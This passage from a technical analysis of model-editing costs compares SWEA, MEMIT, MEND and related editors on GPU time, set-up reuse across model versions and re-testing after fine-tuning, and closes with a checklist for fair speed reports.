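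Including the time to choose layers by causal tracing would instead increase SWEA's speedup, since MEMIT requires choosing layers and SWEA does not. Tracing 1,000 facts in GPT-J takes about 2,800 restored runs per fact, or four hours in total on an A6000. If MEMIT's 28.46 hours exclude tracing, adding it raises SWEA's speedup from 1.9 to 2.2. A developer who takes the layers from a published paper would save those four hours.

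The quality of SWEA's edits is a better argument for it than its speed. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, its combined score was 89.6, compared with 69.6 for MEMIT and 83.2 for PMET. On zsRE, however, it scored only 25.5, compared with 23.1 for MEMIT.

Timing a single large batch also leaves out some of SWEA's work. When a new request concerns a previously edited subject, the program recomputes that subject's vector from all its requests. If ten facts about one company arrive one at a time, and the work grows with the number of requests, the program handles 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 requests instead of ten. Each query also requires a search for stored names. The published algorithm tries every run of consecutive tokens in the prompt, and a 1,000-token prompt contains 500,500 such runs. Limiting names to ten tokens would cut this to about 10,000.

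### Replacing the model

Because each new version of a model needs its own set-up and all the edits again, the cost of a fact grows with the number of versions. If a fact stays in use for V versions, and each version holds N facts, its total cost is

V · (S/N + m)

Suppose a company keeps 10,000 facts up to date and replaces its model every six months. Over two years, it edits each fact four times, which takes 4 × 20.2 = 81 seconds of GPU time with the full text sample and 4 × 5.8 = 23 seconds with the small one. A paper that reports 5.8 seconds per edit gives a quarter of the lower total.

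With the small sample, nearly all of this time goes into repeating the edits, so shortening the set-up further would hardly help. The developer could save more by testing the new model first, because it may have learned some of the facts from newer training data. The company can keep its written requests and tests, which cost far more than the GPU time. An edit needs 50 to 135 queries to break even with a note, and the count restarts with each model version because notes carry over and edits don't. A fact that users ask about 40 times in six months would never reach that point, even if it stayed in use for years.

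Smaller changes to a model can also make the set-up obsolete. In the RLEdit experiments, the original MEND and MALMEN each trained a hypernetwork once, before the first edit. Modified versions retrained it after every three batches to keep up with the edited model. On zsRE, this raised MEND's time from 0.97 to 5.93 seconds per edit and MALMEN's from 2.28 to 9.43. There were about 133 retrainings over 400 batches, each taking roughly five minutes for MEND and seven for MALMEN. Retraining hardly helped on Llama-3-8B, where MALMEN's efficacy rose from 9.9% to 12.2% and MEND's stayed at zero. On Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN's rose from 46.6% to 57.0%.

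Edits caused those changes, so the results don't show whether an edited fact survives ordinary fine-tuning. The speed tests of RLEdit, UltraEdit and SWEA don't show this either, because their models received no other training between the edits and the final test. There is a little more evidence that classifiers that read activations keep working after fine-tuning, since the detector of ROME edits still worked on an instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL. But that test covered only one small model and one kind of edit, and a probe for truth may depend on different features of the activations.

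Until somebody measures this, a developer can test the edits again after each round of fine-tuning. For 10,000 facts with three 20-token prompts each, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about seven minutes to process the prompts on an A6000. Generating the answers takes longer, but the whole test still takes much less time than the 16 hours needed to redo all the edits. Only the facts that fail the test would need a new edit.

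### What a fair cost report should state

A developer could compare published methods much more easily if each report of an editor's speed included the following:

- the model, the GPU, the numerical precision and the number of facts per update;
- the set-up time on its own, with the number of tokens or training examples, and whether the researchers computed the files or downloaded them;
- the time spent choosing layers and other settings, including failed runs;
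- the number of facts that share the set-up, and the total time as well as the average;
- the name of the baseline behind each speedup, with its set-up counted in the same way and reduced where a cheaper version exists;
- the added time for each later query, and the peak memory with and without the model's weights;
- the success rate in freely written answers, and the scores on general abilities, for the same edited model that the researchers timed;
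- the hours people spent writing requests and checking results;
- the steps a developer has to repeat after fine-tuning or replacing the model.
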